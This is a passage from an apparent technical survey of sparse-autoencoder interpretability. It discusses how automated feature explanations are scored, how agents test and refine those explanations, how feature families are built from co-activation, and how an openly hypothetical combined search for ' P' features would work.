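Yes-or-no tests also ignore how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang give the judge three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of a feature's activation distribution, and ask it to rank them using only the explanation. A random ranking is right one time in six. In a check with 80 artificial features, they wrote a second explanation for each that swapped the causes of high and middle activation. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A test in which the judge predicts activation in coarse steps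 did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. Yes-or-no tests could hardly detect the swap, since it doesn't change when a feature fires, but the result does show that they miss errors about activation strength. A ranking test would be useful for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose weak activations are often on things other than the bridge.

Zhang and Wang then applied their test to more than 600 SAEs. The judge ranked all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% for the rest. The judge therefore did slightly worse on the most active features, which is unhelpful for anyone who wants to refine a broad, very active parent.

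High scores don't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, either. Features from Bricken and colleagues' model with shuffled weights outscored those from the real model, mainly because so many of the shuffled model's features fire on a single token. Among the remaining features, those from the real model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model scored about as well as neurons. The " P" features all have the same top token, so they are among the features for which a high score is the weakest evidence of learning.

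Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Its detection score was only 0.6. To score explanations of such features, they have the model write with and without an intervention on the feature, and check whether the altered text makes the explanation $z$ more probable to a second model:

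$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid\text{altered text})-\log p(z\mid\text{unaltered text})\big]$$

This could help with siblings that fire on the same token but predict different continuations. It would help less with the base64 letter and digit features, which promote nearly the same tokens.

Agreement with human annotators is only modest reassurance about automated reading. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 features and found that most of their interpretability scores differed by less than two points. But both rated each feature from passages that activate it, without having to say how it differs from its siblings.

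### Agents that test their own explanations

A person can test an explanation of a feature by writing new text and checking whether the feature fires. Language models can now do this too. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reads the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and the system measures the activation. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it or tries a different test. Finally, it combines the surviving explanations.

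They compared this with Neuronpedia's single-pass method, also using GPT-5, on ten features from each of 12 layers, four in each of three models. On average, the score for whether text written from an explanation activates the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the score for predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The " P" calculation may explain why the second score changed so little. Existing text rarely contains the near misses that show an explanation is too broad, whereas text written from a broad explanation will often match a sibling feature instead.

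One of their examples is a refined feature with its parent's label. Neuronpedia described a feature in Qwen3-4B as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", but the feature fired on neither. It fires on the ending of "can't".

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write explanations using activations as feedback, reports similar corrections. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but text written from that description didn't activate it at all. The feature responds to code in the Dart programming language. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

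These are the mistakes that matter for refined features, and the agents corrected them without human help. The method is less likely to detect explanations that are too narrow. If the feature for "can't" also fired on an unrelated word in legal documents, an explanation that left this out would still produce text that activates the feature. *SAGE* allows several explanations per feature, but it starts from the ten strongest examples and may miss behavior that none of them shows. Testing the explanation on random samples of the feature's activations would be more likely to reveal it.

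Agents can also search for features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) pairs an agent that finds features with one that proposes, refines and ranks explanations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents search. An agent receives a description of a concept and can submit up to 64 texts at a time. It sees which features fire most strongly and how they rank in the full dictionary, revises its texts, and then chooses one feature. The benchmark tests that choice on separate texts and by steering (changing the feature's strength to see how the output changes).

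This automates the manual search by prompt, and an agent can try far more contexts than a person would, but it finds only features that activate on the texts it tries. A benchmark for refined features would also have to require a set of features and count the missing ones, because an agent could find one good " P" feature and pass a test like this without noticing the rest.

### Families from features that fire together

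O'Neill and colleagues label features with a language model, then use activations to group them into families. GPT-4o reads the five abstracts that activate a feature most strongly, along with some that don't activate it, and writes a label. A smaller model then predicts whether the feature fires on six other abstracts. Only features whose F1 score and correlation are both at least 0.8 can join a family.

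The next step links features that often fire together and keeps the strongest links that connect them without forming a loop. In each link, the more frequent feature is the parent. This gives a set of trees, in which a feature and everything below it form a family. O'Neill and colleagues then remove the parents and rebuild the trees, for three rounds in all, to find smaller and overlapping families. They keep only one of any two families that share more than 60% of their features.

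Finally, GPT-4o writes one description for each family and predicts which abstracts activate it. The median F1 score ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across SAEs, and the median family had five to seven features. Between 23% and 41% of all features belonged to a family whose description met the 0.8 standard.

Labelling features before the search excludes any that the language model explains badly, and these may include the most interesting refinements. The base64 feature for encoded text could easily have been excluded this way. The family scores don't reveal these exclusions. They are also a weak check for features that don't belong in a family, because a broad description can fit the family even if one of its features doesn't refine the parent.

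Peng and colleagues search first and label afterwards. They went through almost 90 million texts, counted how often features in their largest Gemini dictionary fired together, and considered only pairs that fired in at least 100 of the same texts. Their overlap conditions left 154,316 pairs, each with a broader feature (the parent) and a narrower one (the child). They then removed direct links that a longer chain already covered. For example, if food is a parent of cheese and cheese is a parent of cheddar, the link from food to cheddar is unnecessary. This left 114,762 parent-child pairs, including those in the chain from food to hash browns. A feature can keep several parents, which suits refinements that belong to more than one broader category.

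No person or language model could have compared all 8.6 billion possible pairs by reading. Decoder cosine would probably have missed many of the parent-child pairs, since children in this dictionary can be nearly perpendicular to their parents. But overlap finds any kind of containment. For example, one feature in the published food family is a child by coverage but represents boilerplate rather than a kind of food, because it fires on the standard sentence about percent daily values on nutrition labels.

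The labels are less reliable than the links. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generated them for the 66 features in the published food and music families. Two of the rice features are called "Nasi goreng" and "Fried rice". Of the five texts listed for the "Nasi goreng" feature, only one names nasi goreng, an Indonesian dish, and three name Yangzhou fried rice, a Chinese one. Of the five for the "Fried rice" feature, two name nasi goreng and three name the Yangzhou dish. These texts show that the labels don't separate the two features. The features may differ mainly by language, since the first has mostly English texts and the second has none, but five texts each aren't enough to tell.

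### A combined search for the " P" features

The search below combines these methods for the broad " P" feature in the 512-feature dictionary and its refinements in the 16,384-feature one. It is an untested illustration built from published methods, and the counts are invented.

The researcher collects 10,000 occurrences of " P" from varied text, such as code, lists of names and scientific papers, and lists every feature in the larger dictionary that fires on any of them, perhaps 900. Most will be general features for the topic or format of the text, so the researcher keeps only the features that fire at least five times as often on " P" as on tokens in general, which might leave 60. This step finds children that a cosine search would miss because their directions are too different from the parent's. It also finds children that have absorbed another feature's role, because it selects features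 by the token they fire on, not by whether two features fire together. It can't find a child whose context is missing from the collected text.

Decoder cosine can fill some of those gaps because it needs no text. The researcher adds every feature whose cosine with the broad feature or any of the 60 is at least 0.3, which brings in another 40. Many of these will be false candidates. Among pairs with similar decoder directions in the same SAE, Zhang and Wang found that one feature's firing positions largely contained the other's in only about 15% of cases, and that the two features fired at largely separate positions in about 22%. A low cut-off is still sensible because the next step can remove the false candidates.

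For each of the 100 candidates, a language model then reads examples from the whole activation range, along with passages where " P" appears but the candidate does not fire. It drafts an explanation and writes new passages to test it. A person reviews the results, paying most attention to candidates with similar explanations. This review removes unrelated neighbours, such as a feature for " B" that happens to promote similar word endings, and corrects explanations that would fit the whole family. Candidates that came from the cosine search and never fired on the original text need a larger collection of text before they can be judged.

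Suppose the researcher accepts 20 features, which together fire on 9,200 of the 10,000 occurrences. The broad feature fires on all 10,000, so 800 are unexplained. The researcher lists the features that fire on those 800. One may be a candidate that the reader rejected too quickly. Another may be a feature for a certain kind of code that fires instead of the " P" features in that context and was too general to pass the first filter. This check can find a missing child that fires on some of the 800 occurrences, but not one that fires only where an accepted sibling also fires. If the larger dictionary still has a broad " P" feature, the researcher has to leave it out of the count, because it would make the unexplained occurrences look explained.

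The last step is ablation. If one of the 20 features represents " P" in code that often continues with "attern", removing it should make "attern" less likely in that code, and should do so more than removing another feature active on the same token. This test exposes features that fire in the right places but contribute little, and explanations that misdescribe a feature's effect on the output. It also guards against the convincing features that SAEs find in networks with random weights, because those networks make no sensible predictions for ablation to damage. Two features with the same effect can each look unimportant when removed one at a time, so it is worth also removing close siblings together.

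Some errors would remain after these steps. The search would miss a rare child feature if its context never appeared in the text and its direction was far from the rest of the family. Two siblings could also differ in a way that neither the person nor the language model identified, as the base64 features did until somebody decoded the strings. Each would then have a plausible but incomplete explanation, even with full coverage and a clear ablation effect. All the steps also use a single dictionary. Repeating the search in a dictionary trained from another seed would show which of the 20 features reappear, but it wouldn't find a distinction in the underlying model that neither dictionary represents.
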